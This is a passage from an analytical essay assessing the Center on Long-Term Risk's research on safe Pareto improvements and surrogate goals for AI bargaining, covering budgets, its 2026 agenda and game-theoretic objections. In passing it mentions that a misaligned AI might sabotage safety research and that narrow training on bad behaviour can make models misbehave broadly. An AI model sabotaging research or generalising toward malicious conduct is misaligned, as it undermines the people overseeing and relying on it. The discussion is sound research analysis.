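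CLR added that, as it understood it, other people who had thought a lot about s-risks broadly shared its enthusiasm for SPIs. It named none of them and cited no survey. The group is also very small, and several of its members have worked at CLR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be.

### What the $400,000 was for

In the December review, CLR also appealed for $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping twelve months of reserves. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers for the personas agenda, one conceptual researcher for strategic readiness and a Community Coordinator, but nobody for SPIs. The rest of the plan was to pay for experiments that need a lot of computing.

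If priority means where the next researcher or dollar should go, CLR's December 2025 budget favoured personas, although CLR gave the two agendas equal prominence. SPI work would have benefited indirectly. The strategic readiness researcher would have helped identify the conditions under which CLR could safely put its SPI proposals into practice, and the coordinator would have built relationships with people who had connections at AI companies, which CLR needed to get its proposals heard there.

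The budget has other possible explanations. Experiments on language models need engineers and computers, while conceptual work mostly needs a few people with an unusual combination of skills. CLR may have doubted that it could find such people, or wanted to settle its proposals before hiring anyone to develop them. Even so, most of a donation made to the appeal because of SPIs would have funded other work.

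### The 2026 agenda

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to spend 2026 turning its proposals for AI companies into concrete, practical requests. It held a workshop on the proposals in February. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), participants from outside the organisation stressed the need to clarify the underlying concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR used this feedback in the agenda that DiGiovanni published in April. By then, the pitch to companies was one part of a programme made up largely of open research questions.

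That programme is mostly about lock-out, which occurs when an early choice by people or AI systems removes the option or the incentive to use an SPI later. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help, but he is not confident enough to ignore the ways they might lose the chance. He therefore does not ask companies to start building surrogate goals into their models. He acknowledges that AI systems might also adopt SPIs too late, after a conflict has broken out, but he emphasises this less because companies are more likely to agree to keep an option open than to use it early.

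The agenda has three workstreams, one of which is evaluations, or tests of how current models behave. For example, a company might ask a model to set up a negotiating agent that can never accept less than 60% of a contract. DiGiovanni wants to detect models that comply without pointing out that the instruction may rule out an SPI later. He would also test whether models suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, whether they can recognise one after reading the definition, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment. Some tests would check for overconfidence, such as treating a question as settled when experts still dispute it. The settings would become more realistic over time, from chats to negotiations between models that delegate to subagents, and then to elaborate strategy games.

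DiGiovanni plans to share the results with safety teams at AI companies and to show that simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its behaviour. He restricts the tests to clear mistakes because a broader attempt to change how models bargain could have large and harmful side effects. He admits that such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that it is unclear how well findings about today's models will apply to later ones. If the tests are disappointing, CLR will put more effort into the other two workstreams.

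Another workstream is conceptual. It covers when each party would want to take part in an SPI at all, and how early decisions might destroy that incentive. It also covers how people could remove the option by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, developers worried about misalignment forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human.

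DiGiovanni hopes to collect such cases and turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. He would also use the cases in the pitch, which he would aim at technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment and may know nothing about the relevant game theory. The pitch would include historical precedents, such as single combat between champions in place of a battle, and would recommend only precautions that take little effort. He may drop the checklist if most of the danger comes from something a checklist can't fix, such as a general race among AI systems to make commitments first.

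The remaining workstream prepares for AI systems to do SPI research themselves. CLR has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though useful for some tasks. It is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can give to models. The tasks include spotting where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", repairing faulty theoretical claims and reproducing unpublished CLR results. CLR plans by default to keep the benchmark private, because companies could use it to train models in conceptual reasoning generally, with effects well beyond SPIs. DiGiovanni also wants to collect examples of good and bad AI assistance and a list of well-defined open questions. He expects to leave some questions that seem important but less urgent or harder to make progress on to future AI systems, such as how an AI's views on decision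 theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs.

### People and output

CLR had started all three workstreams by summer 2026. It had published a short report on whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, written up its thinking on the game theory, and begun the benchmark. But in the summer update it said its "very limited capacity" was holding back progress.

The following figures for 2025 and 2026 compare the two agendas.

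| | Model personas | SPIs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer fellows, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers CLR hoped to hire with the $400,000 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer fellows, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Items on CLR's research list for 2026 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The one SPI fellow in 2026 had an outside mentor, Nathaniel Sauerberg. CLR staff also led three projects on personas, with fifteen mentees in total. The publication counts are more even, with five items on SPIs and nine on personas. Five SPI items in a year is far above the earlier rate, but all five are agendas, posts or guides, while four of the personas items are research papers, including one in *Nature*. So SPIs are one of CLR's two main agendas, but they receive much less than half of its effort.

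The personas agenda is a strong alternative use of that effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes it as the study of how malicious tendencies such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models, and how to steer models away from them. CLR researchers helped discover that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others followed up on the work. AI companies have not taken up SPI research in the same way. This difference could be a reason to put the next researcher on personas, where CLR has shown it can influence others, or on SPIs, since large companies are less likely to do SPI research themselves.

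The two agendas also depend on each other to some extent. An AI that enjoys hurting its opponent would lose something if a harmless threat replaced a real one, so it would have a reason to refuse. Work that makes AI systems less spiteful would therefore also make SPIs easier to agree on.

CLR seems to have become more inclined to add SPI researchers during 2026. In August it was due to run a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to assess candidates for the SPI research roles it now planned to fill. This hiring plan is a better sign of priority than the annual review was, although it doesn't show that the team has grown. CLR has published no later figures. Its transparency page, updated in October 2026, has no entry for any year after 2025, and its *Updates* page lists the summer update as the most recent.

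### Outside CLR

Baumann publicised surrogate goals more than anyone else in the early years, but he soon shifted much of his attention to other topics. In 2019, the year of his last listed posts on surrogate goals, he also wrote about risk factors, which are conditions, such as inadequate governance, that make many different s-risks more likely or more severe. He preferred this approach because descriptions of individual scenarios tend to be highly speculative. That criticism applies to surrogate goals, since they protect against one particular scenario. In 2020 he and David Althaus wrote about malevolent leaders, observing that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes.

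The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, shares these wider interests. Better political institutions would be useful even if AI systems never threatened one another, while a surrogate goal is useful only if they do. None of this means that Baumann rejected SPIs. He stayed close to the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose transparency page listed him as one of its five trustees in November 2025.

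CLR's annual review mentions a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, but the money funded experiments on whether training models in zero-sum games makes them spiteful, not work on SPIs. The foundation did host an online seminar on SPIs by Sauerberg in March 2026. Its *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) page presents the seminar as the first in a series called "Fellows' Spotlight", which suggests that Sauerberg is one of the foundation's own fellows. If so, the foundation probably also supports some of his research. One seminar and perhaps one fellow show that the foundation considers SPIs a legitimate topic within cooperative AI, but not that it ranks them above the many other topics it could support.

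When he gave the talk, Sauerberg was a computer science PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin and a former CLR summer fellow. The same few people appear throughout this history. Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals at CLR, wrote the main paper with Conitzer, worked with Sauerberg on later ones and advised DiGiovanni on the 2026 agenda. The field is neglected in the sense funders care about, but its small size also means that few people without a prior connection to CLR have looked closely at the idea and decided to work on it.

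At least one researcher who looked closely at SPIs, Vojta Kovarik, always ended up giving priority to other research. He wrote *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* in 2021 and has thought about SPIs a great deal since, but when CLR published its agenda in 2026, he explained that the reason was that he had not found good enough ways to make progress on them. He did not call the idea worthless, and he suggested adding to the agenda a list of example scenarios in which SPIs should be able to help if most of the research had already succeeded. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important but was not sure what Kovarik had in mind. The agenda does promise scenarios, but they describe how AI systems might lose the option of using an SPI and assume that the option would have been worth having.

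## The argument for giving the designs priority

CLR gives its reasons for working on SPIs in several documents. Together they form an argument with five premises:

1. Conflict between powerful AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale.
2. SPIs reduce the cost of such conflict even when the parties disagree about what a fair split would be.
3. SPIs leave bargaining power as it was, so they are less likely to backfire than training an AI to demand more or concede less.
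4. Few people work on SPIs.
5. AI systems capable of such a conflict might still fail to use SPIs.

The argument concludes that more people should work on SPIs, but this doesn't follow from its five premises alone. They could all be true while the extra work achieved nothing, for example because AI companies ignored it or the open problems proved too hard. Even useful work might do less good than what the same people would otherwise have done. The argument therefore also needs an estimate of how much difference additional work would make.

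### Whether capable AI systems would fight

AI systems might be much better than people at avoiding war. An AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival was satisfied about its commitments. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton describes both possibilities in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* but gives several reasons why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad human-level abilities, might fight anyway. An AI that stops to make itself easier to inspect may fall behind rivals that don't. AI systems may also become able to start a destructive war well before they can examine one another or design successors. In the far future, a civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others could learn it only by running simulations that use a lot of resources. And even perfect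 inspection would not help two AIs that each fixed a demand before seeing the other's, like the two successors that both claim 60%.

These arguments make conflict plausible but don't show how likely it is. The chance of a conflict that SPIs could help with is also lower than the chance of AI conflict in general, because SPIs help only when both sides would rather avoid the fight. An AI that wanted its opponent to suffer might refuse a harmless substitute. Clifton thinks an AI is quite unlikely to be so spiteful that no deal could appeal to it, though milder spite would still leave fewer acceptable deals. Early in AI development, if AI systems fight because they can't yet inspect each other, they may also be unable to verify an SPI.

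### Bargaining without agreeing on what is fair

Instead of using an SPI, AI systems could agree on a rule for dividing things fairly and always follow it. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, war was worth 60 to a strong state and 20 to its weaker opponent. If the strong state receives x, it gains x − 60 compared with war and its opponent gains 80 − x. The product of these gains is largest when x is 70. Each state then gains 10, which is also its average gain from the lottery that replaces a war.

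If both AIs accept the rule and agree on the payoffs, they have little need for an SPI, because they get an efficient deal without any real or simulated conflict. But other rules also look fair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for example, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. It divides the territory the same way as Nash's rule, but the two rules can give different answers in other cases.

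Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each gets nothing without a deal. The first values every unit equally, while the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second. That fraction is two-thirds, so they get about 67 and 33. If each AI insists on the rule that favours it, the first demands 67 and the second demands 50. Their demands add up to 117 units, although each is based on a respectable theory of fairness.

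DiGiovanni argues that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on a fair split, and that SPIs are attractive because they don't require such agreement. Both AIs can keep their demands, and the SPI changes only what happens when the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the parties also don't need to agree on how likely a clash is.

This premise seems right, though the parties still have to agree on an SPI. If they can't, renegotiation can limit the damage, but DiGiovanni and colleagues proved this only under certain assumptions.

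Fair division and SPIs are also compatible. Two AIs could try to agree on a fair split first and use an SPI if they failed. Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which parties whose initial commitments clash bargain again, and he describes SPIs as a failsafe of this general kind. Even an AI with a good theory of fairness would have reason to want an SPI, because its rival might have a different theory.

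### Leaving bargaining power unchanged

An invented example shows why it matters that SPIs leave demands unchanged. AI A and AI B divide a resource worth 100. A makes a demand, and B either takes the rest or refuses. If B refuses, there is a conflict and each loses 100. Larger demands make conflict more likely. The table gives the average payoffs, first without an SPI and then with an SPI that makes the payoff from conflict 0 for both sides.

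| A's demand | Chance of conflict | A and B, real conflict | A and B, with the SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 33 and 52 | 38 and 57 |
| 50 | 10% | 35 and 35 | 45 and 45 |
| 60 | 20% | 28 and 12 | 48 and 32 |

Without an SPI, A does best by demanding 50. If its developers train it to be tougher, so that it demands 60, the chance of conflict doubles. If they train it to be more accommodating, so that it demands 40, conflict becomes rarer, but A's average payoff falls to 33 while B's rises to 52. Developers who care about A's interests would have a reason to undo that training. With an SPI, A still demands 50, and each side gets 45.

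DiGiovanni argues that SPIs are unusually robust, partly because an SPI that preserves demands makes conflict no more likely and neither party easier to exploit, while other well-meant changes to AI bargaining can make outcomes worse. Clifton points out, for example, that if AI systems became somewhat better at making credible commitments, they might commit to carrying out threats more often, and total losses from conflict could rise.

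But DiGiovanni adds the condition "all else equal", and the table shows why he needs it. In each row, both parties do better with the SPI than without it. Once conflict is harmless, however, A does best to demand 60, which leaves B with 32, less than the 35 it was getting before anyone proposed an SPI. So the premise is true if A's demand stays fixed, but not if A can raise its demand because it expects the SPI to protect it.

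Unlike a surrogate goal, a policy of refusing all threats is meant to change bargaining power. It does better than a surrogate goal against threateners it deters and worse against those who go ahead anyway.

In the earlier worked example, a target with a surrogate goal loses an average of 16 per threat. A target that refuses everything loses nothing if the threatener stays away and 100 if it goes ahead. The refusing target therefore loses less on average if fewer than 16% of would-be threateners go ahead, and more if the share is higher.

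The threshold falls as the threatened harm gets worse. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, and the target with the surrogate goal still conceded 80% of the time, refusal would be the better policy only if fewer than 0.16% of threateners went ahead. People who worry about s-risks have such extreme harms in mind, so they have good reason to want protection that still works when a threatener has misjudged its target.

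Baumann's suggestion of adopting a surrogate goal before refusing threats would combine the two policies, but it gives up threatener-neutrality.

### How few people work on them and how far they agree

Plausibly, few people work on SPIs. But people can neglect a subject because they have looked at it and preferred something else, as Kovarik did, so the views of informed people matter.

The Center on Long-Term Risk claimed in its annual review that others who had thought a lot about s-risks broadly agree with it about SPIs, but it didn't name them. Besides Yudkowsky's interest, there is some indirect evidence for this claim in the Center's 2026 agenda. The Center credits seven people there, including Lukas Finnveden, with significant input, though it doesn't claim their full endorsement.

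Finnveden had also included surrogate goals and SPIs in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, a list of possible work on AI. But one of his favourite projects on cooperation is to study the personalities of AI systems and find properties that are easy to influence, which is closer to CLR's personas agenda than to SPIs.

Several people who know the subject take SPIs seriously, but that doesn't show they would fund SPIs ahead of the alternatives. CLR's sentence in the annual review is about SPIs as an approach to bargaining. Someone could like the approach very much and still think AI systems will adopt it without help.

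### Whether AI systems would use the designs anyway

CLR largely shares that expectation, although DiGiovanni calls it "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". He doesn't give a figure, but the value of further work depends heavily on it. If AI systems would use SPIs unaided in 80% of the relevant conflicts, further work could make a difference in the other 20%. At 99%, it could make a difference in only 1% and would be worth one-twentieth as much.

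DiGiovanni's main reason for doubt is lock-out, which takes two forms.

In implementation lock-out, an AI can no longer carry out an SPI even if everyone wants one. Suppose an AI instructs its negotiator to accept nothing below 60% and to sabotage the other side's factories if that side refuses. Rivals can audit these instructions, and the AI makes them impossible to change because otherwise nobody would believe them. Its rival does the same. When the demands clash, both AIs would prefer to simulate the sabotage and accept the result, but their negotiators have no authority to agree to this.

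The AIs could have avoided the problem with an extra line in each set of instructions, permitting any substitute for sabotage that both sides prefer. Neither would have had to demand less. Developers can cause a similar lock-out, as in DiGiovanni's example of an AI that is not allowed to change its values without human approval.

In incentive lock-out, the AIs could still carry out an SPI, but at least one of them is unwilling to join. The table above shows how this might happen. A expects an SPI to make conflict harmless, so it locks in a demand of 60 instead of 50. B has foreseen that some AIs would do this and has committed never to join an SPI with one that does. B's commitment makes sense in advance, since B expects 32 from an AI that raises its demand and 35 from one that expects a real conflict and demands 50. But A acted before it learned of B's commitment and now can't lower its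 demand. They have a real conflict 20% of the time, and their average payoffs are 28 for A and 12 for B, so both do worse than if nobody had thought of SPIs.

Developers could cause this kind of lock-out by doing things in the wrong order. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If an AI instead sets its demands first and then passes them to a successor with a surrogate goal, it chooses them without fearing the threats the successor will face. Other parties may then refuse to treat the surrogate as a substitute for the original goal.

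The obvious reply is that an AI able to wage such a war could also recognize the remedy. A few people worked out the main ideas, often alongside other research, and have published them, and both sides gain from using them. An AI that can bind its successors and audit its rivals should easily understand why a lottery is better than a war, and should also see the danger of lock-out.

This is a good answer to the worry that no AI will think of SPIs. It is less convincing about lock-out, because an AI has to understand the remedy before anyone makes the commitment that rules it out. A very capable AI might inherit restrictions from developers who had never heard of surrogate goals, or commitments from an earlier AI that was clever enough to send out a negotiator but not to foresee the consequences. Clifton similarly points out that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts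 before they can reflect on their own reasoning well enough to anticipate those conflicts.

Greater general ability also might not bring good judgment about bargaining. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar approaches. In CLR's experience in early 2026, models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs. This supports him a little, but he calls the evidence anecdotal, and later models may do much better. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is a more lasting concern. An AI's views on decision theory could affect whether an SPI appeals to it, and DiGiovanni notes that such views are not self-correcting. A more capable AI might therefore never find a reason to abandon its predecessors' views.

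But many of these problems come from haste, and developers could tell AI systems not to make irreversible commitments before considering the alternatives. They don't need a theory of SPIs to give this advice, and they have many other reasons to give it. DiGiovanni himself allows that making people and AI systems aware of SPIs might be enough to prevent some of the mistakes. If general caution and a little awareness prevented nearly all lock-out, specialists would have little left to do.

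However, general caution could sometimes be the wrong advice. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that trying to prevent lock-out might excessively delay commitments that would support SPIs. An AI that follows a rule of waiting might adopt a surrogate goal only after it has made its demands. Or it might wait until a rival has committed itself, and DiGiovanni thinks it could be harder to give agents a reason to use SPIs when one of them moves first. Developers would then need to know which commitments an AI should make early and which it should postpone. Nobody can yet tell them this with confidence, which is the strongest reason to do specialised research now.

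Even so, much of the research could probably wait. AI assistants may soon do it faster than people can, and they may have less reason to sabotage it than other safety research. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that a misaligned AI has no clear motive to undermine work on SPIs, because SPIs are meant to leave every party better off. The urgent questions are those that developers must answer before their systems can make irreversible commitments. There isn't much time to answer them if that point is only a few years away, but human researchers may contribute little by starting now if AI assistants become good at this kind of reasoning first.

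### The value of the work as a product

We can combine these considerations by writing the value of a programme of work, such as a small team's research over several years, as a product of four factors:

value = chance of such a conflict × share of cases in which AI systems would not use SPIs anyway × share of that gap the work closes × chance that the design works

The result is how much the work reduces the probability of a catastrophe. With invented factors of 5%, 20%, 2% and 25%, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.00005, or one chance in 20,000. That may be well worth funding if the catastrophe is bad enough, but the estimate is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

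Each of the main objections attacks a particular factor.

| Factor | Invented value | Objections that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a conflict | 0.05 | Capable AI systems will make deals, or will fight only when one of them wants to do harm |
| Share of cases in which AI systems would not use SPIs anyway | 0.2 | An AI able to wage such a war will see the remedy |
| Share of that gap the work closes | 0.02 | Companies will ignore the advice, general caution is enough, or AI assistants will soon do the research |
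| Chance that the design works | 0.25 | AI systems will raise their demands, rivals can't verify the design, or the AI won't respond to threats as intended |

Few people research this topic, which bears on the third factor because each additional person is more likely to find something new in a neglected field. SPIs are also said to preserve bargaining power and not to require agreement about fairness, which supports the fourth factor.

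The third factor could be negative. If CLR persuaded companies to prepare for SPIs and the companies' AI systems raised their demands in response, the work would have done harm. The 2% in the example could therefore be an average. A 75% chance of closing 4% of the gap and a 25% chance of widening it by 4% give an expected effect of 2%, but a programme with those odds is far riskier than one certain to close 2%.

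An objection can matter without being decisive. Halving each factor in the example lowers the product to one in 320,000, and doubling each raises it to one in 1,250. People who have read the same arguments could easily disagree by that much. The factors may also depend on one another.

The formula is more useful for comparing projects than for producing a final number. In the example, the SPI programme would do as much good as a project that reduced the 5% chance of conflict by one part in a thousand, to 4.995%. CLR's work on spiteful AI might achieve this, even if AI systems were certain to discover SPIs for themselves. A donor who thought that work could reduce the chance of conflict by two parts in a thousand for the same money should fund it first. But if the donor also thought that AI systems would fail to use SPIs in 50% of cases instead of 20%, the SPI programme would be worth two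 and a half times as much, and the donor should fund it first instead.

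## Whether the benefit survives when agents plan around it

In the earlier example with invented payoffs, AI A raised its demand from 50 to 60 once an SPI had made conflict harmless. Vojta Kovarik made this kind of adjustment his main objection to the designs in 2021. He argued that they work fully as intended only if, outside the situation the SPI applies to, everyone behaves as though it did not exist.

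He illustrates this assumption with a story about a fairy. Several people have sent out representatives whose decisions will bind them and whom they can no longer influence. The Surrogate Fairy, whose existence nobody had suspected, then arrives with a magical contract. If they all sign it, she will replace some of the bad outcomes with ones that are better for everyone, so they have every reason to sign. Problems arise when people expect the fairy and choose their representatives accordingly.

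### The caravan and the bandits

In Kovarik's main example, a merchant sends a caravan with goods worth 10 through a forest, and bandits decide whether to ambush it. Each side spends 1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the other 8, so each ends up with 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and each gets −2. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, it makes 9 and they get nothing. Kovarik assumes that the caravan normally gives in, because otherwise people would have little reason to be bandits.

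Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed, and the caravan responds to an unarmed demand as it would to an armed one. If it gives in, both sides get 4, because nothing is ruined. If it resists, it keeps its 9, and the bandits go hungry and get −1. Either way, both sides do better than if the caravan had responded the same way to armed bandits.

But the merchant instructs the caravan before it leaves, and knows that the SPI exists. The table shows the payoffs, with the caravan's first.

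| Merchant's instruction | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant tells the caravan to do. A merchant who realises this should order the caravan to resist, because the merchant then gets 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is therefore for the caravan to resist and the bandits to use the SPI. This leaves the bandits with −1, down from the 3 they got before the SPI was available.

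If the bandits can take up farming for a payoff of 1, they will, and the merchant will still make 9. Nobody gets hurt, and few people will feel sorry for the bandits, but the same thing can happen to people whose work the merchant needs. Kovarik replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers quit, they earn 1 elsewhere, and a caravan that travels without them loses 1. Because the merchant has an incentive to resist, the rangers quit, and the merchant stays at home and earns 0. Without the SPI, both sides could have got 3 in equilibrium, so the option of a safe improvement has hurt both.

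The result changes in other settings. If the same merchant and bandits meet repeatedly, the bandits can threaten to bring back their weapons if the caravan ever resists, and this can keep both sides at 4. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives any instructions, they will refuse the SPI. The caravan then gives in to armed bandits as before, and the bandits get 3 instead of −1. In the discussion of his post, Kovarik added a worse possibility, in which each side thinks it is committing first. The bandits then come armed to make the caravan give in, the caravan has orders to resist because it expects them to be unarmed, and both get −2. This case is the most troubling for anyone worried about s-risks, because the possibility of an SPI has caused a real fight that would not otherwise have happened.

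Demands can harden without anyone scheming. Suppose many caravans and groups of bandits meet at random, and more profitable habits spread. If 80% of the bandits come unarmed, a caravan that always resists makes 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 on average, while one that always gives in makes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. Resisting is more profitable when more than half of the bandits are unarmed. Similarly, companies that chose their AI negotiators purely by results could end up with tougher ones. Kovarik expected AI systems that bargain for many different people and institutions to develop roughly like this.

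### Whether people could keep their behaviour fixed

Kovarik guessed, with 75% confidence, that surrogate goals and SPIs would turn out to restate what people already do informally to limit conflict, with similar benefits and limitations. For example, two people who shout at each other without fighting physically may be using something like an SPI, though fear of the police could also explain their restraint. He expected the designs to be of some use, but not to solve every problem with threats. He still thought they were worth studying, partly because AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments and at being transparent to one another.

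Oesterheld replied that he and others who had written about the designs already knew the parties' behaviour had to stay fixed. He also thought this requirement was less unrealistic than Kovarik did. An agent that immediately gives itself a surrogate goal makes all its later decisions with that goal, so it gets no chance to exploit the protection while it is still indifferent to surrogate threats.

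In another of Oesterheld's examples, two people leave a dispute to lawyers. They agree by contract to pay each lawyer according to the payoffs in the SPI version of the game, which counts certain harmless outcomes as bad. A client can beg their lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring this. Oesterheld admits that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer, though he doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovarik suspects that people are better at judging this than they realise.

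Kovarik's worry seems stronger for AI than for lawyers. A developer could test each candidate negotiator in thousands of simulated disputes and would learn far more about its aggressiveness than a client can learn about a lawyer's. Oesterheld acknowledges a similar danger over longer periods. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, he says it would be a problem if someone planning to use surrogate goals in twenty years made many earlier decisions differently because of that plan, including decisions about how to train AI systems.

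Another participant in the discussion suggested a stronger commitment. The caravan would work out the best policy for a world in which all bandits come armed, and follow it even when they come unarmed. Bandits would agree to leave their weapons behind only for caravans that had made this commitment. A caravan that would have given in to armed bandits then also gives in to unarmed ones, and each side gets 4.

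Kovarik agreed that this would work but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment. Once unarmed demands are common, a world without them is a remote hypothetical, and merchants there might have developed quite different habits. The caravan may not know what it would have done in that world, and the bandits would also have to believe what it claimed. He thought the commitment would be more realistic for a single AI with a decisive advantage over everyone else, but added that such an AI might think of SPIs without help.

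### Why beating the default is not enough

Oesterheld himself has pointed out what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. As DiGiovanni restates the problem, showing that an SPI is better for everyone than some default way of playing does not show that it is better than every other option. Agents might therefore prefer another option to both.

In the desert example, the two parliaments can be sure that the harmless game is at least as good for them as the armed one. But Aliceland could tell its commission that yielding would be a catastrophe, so that the commission always raises an army and demands the desert. If Bobbesia's commission knew this, it would yield, because 0 is better than a war worth −3, and Aliceland would get 2. In the equilibrium described earlier, the SPI gives each country an average of only 1. The merchant's order to resist is a similar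 option. The SPI raises the merchant's payoff from 3 to 4, but the merchant would rather have 9.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditional instructions address part of this problem. If Bobbesia disarms only when Aliceland has given its own commission the same instruction, Aliceland can't turn aggressive and still benefit from Bobbesia's disarmament. Following the SPI is then an equilibrium, but so is Aliceland always demanding the desert and Bobbesia always yielding. The proof shows that an SPI can be stable, but not why both parliaments would choose it over equilibria that one of them prefers.

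One way to close the gap is to adopt the surrogate goal before making other commitments, as Oesterheld advises in a remark that DiGiovanni quotes. The agent then compares having the surrogate goal with not having it, and leaves open whether to become more aggressive. This works only if agents make these decisions in that order, which the merchant would prefer not to do because he profits from planning ahead.

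A more ambitious way to close the gap is to find an SPI that improves on every strategy an agent might consider. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé designed their renegotiation programs to do this.

### Why an agent would agree to renegotiate

An agent can add a renegotiation clause to any bargaining program, however aggressive. If Aliceland prefers "always demand the desert" to every other program, it can instead use "always demand the desert, but renegotiate if this leads to war". DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent expects to do at least as well with the clause as without it, whatever the rest of its program does.

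They don't assume that agents predict each other correctly. In their meeting example, an assistant can secure 1 by accepting the other side's favourite slot. If it insists on its owner's favourite, it gets 3 if the other assistant backs down and 0 otherwise, so it should expect to do better by insisting if it thinks the chance of the other backing down is above one third. If both assistants are that optimistic, both insist and there is no meeting, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

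Adding the renegotiation clause seems to carry almost no risk, because it changes what happens only when both sides propose the same improvement. The clause can hurt an agent only if others treat it worse for having one. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain this won't happen, reasoning that it would be odd to punish a program for a clause that doesn't change how it treats you. Under this assumption, every agent is willing to include some renegotiation clause.

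With a more elaborate clause and a similar assumption, they prove that no agent does worse than it would by fully conceding. More exactly, each agent gets at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no one can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1.

This floor protects an agent from the worst results of a failed bargain, but the agent can still end up worse off than if nobody had thought of renegotiation. Suppose an assistant thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other will back down. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so it concedes and takes 1. If it expects the two assistants to fall back to the third slot whenever they disagree, insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so it insists. If the other assistant insists too, its owner now gets 1 instead of the 3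 they would have got if the first assistant had conceded. Renegotiation improves the outcome for any given pair of programs, but the assistant chose a more aggressive program because it expected to renegotiate, so Kovarik's objection applies here too.

### Choosing between SPIs

The parties also have to agree on the same SPI, which can itself be a bargaining problem. Kovarik imagines two friends on a night out who both want to be the cool one, with the other as wingman. The cool one gets 3 and the wingman gets 0. If both act as wingmen, each gets 1, and if both try to be cool, each gets 0. They could agree to draw lots for the role whenever both try to be cool. This is an SPI whatever the odds, because any lottery is at least as good for both as getting 0. But each friend wants better odds, and if one insists on a 70% chance and the other on 60%, both get 0 again. Even odds are the obvious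 compromise between friends, but AI systems fighting over a large resource may not have an obvious compromise.

In the solution from DiGiovanni and colleagues, each agent names a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the agents pick an outcome from the overlap that can't be swapped for another one there that is better for one agent and no worse for the other. In the meeting example, each assistant might accept its own owner's favourite slot and the third slot. Only the third slot is on both lists, so they choose it. If one assistant also accepts the other's favourite, they choose that slot instead, because it is worth 3 to one owner and still 1 to the other. An assistant can therefore accept the third slot without giving up its owner's chance of getting 3.

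An assistant that was more generous could lose that chance. If it also accepted the other side's favourite slot, the other assistant would have a reason to strike every other slot from its own list. So the proof relies only on fallbacks that leave the other side no better off than conceding would have. Even these offers have to depend on the other agent's program. Suppose two agents were about to renegotiate to an outcome worth 2 to the first and 0.5 to the second. If the first agent had also accepted an outcome worth 1 to each, they might have ended up there instead, leaving the first agent worse off. A program that can first check what the other would accept can avoid making such an offer.

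The floor helps little when conceding is almost as bad as fighting. In the game between the two friends, it doesn't help at all, because the wingman gets 0, the same as when both try to be cool. In the earlier version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 and each driver gets −9 in a crash, so the floor is 10 better than a crash. The disasters that motivate s-risk research are much more like the crash. Oesterheld similarly replied to Kovarik that, in the kinds of games that inspired surrogate goals, any SPI that leaves no room for further safe improvement is far better than the worst outcome, so it matters less to the parties which SPI they get than whether they get one.

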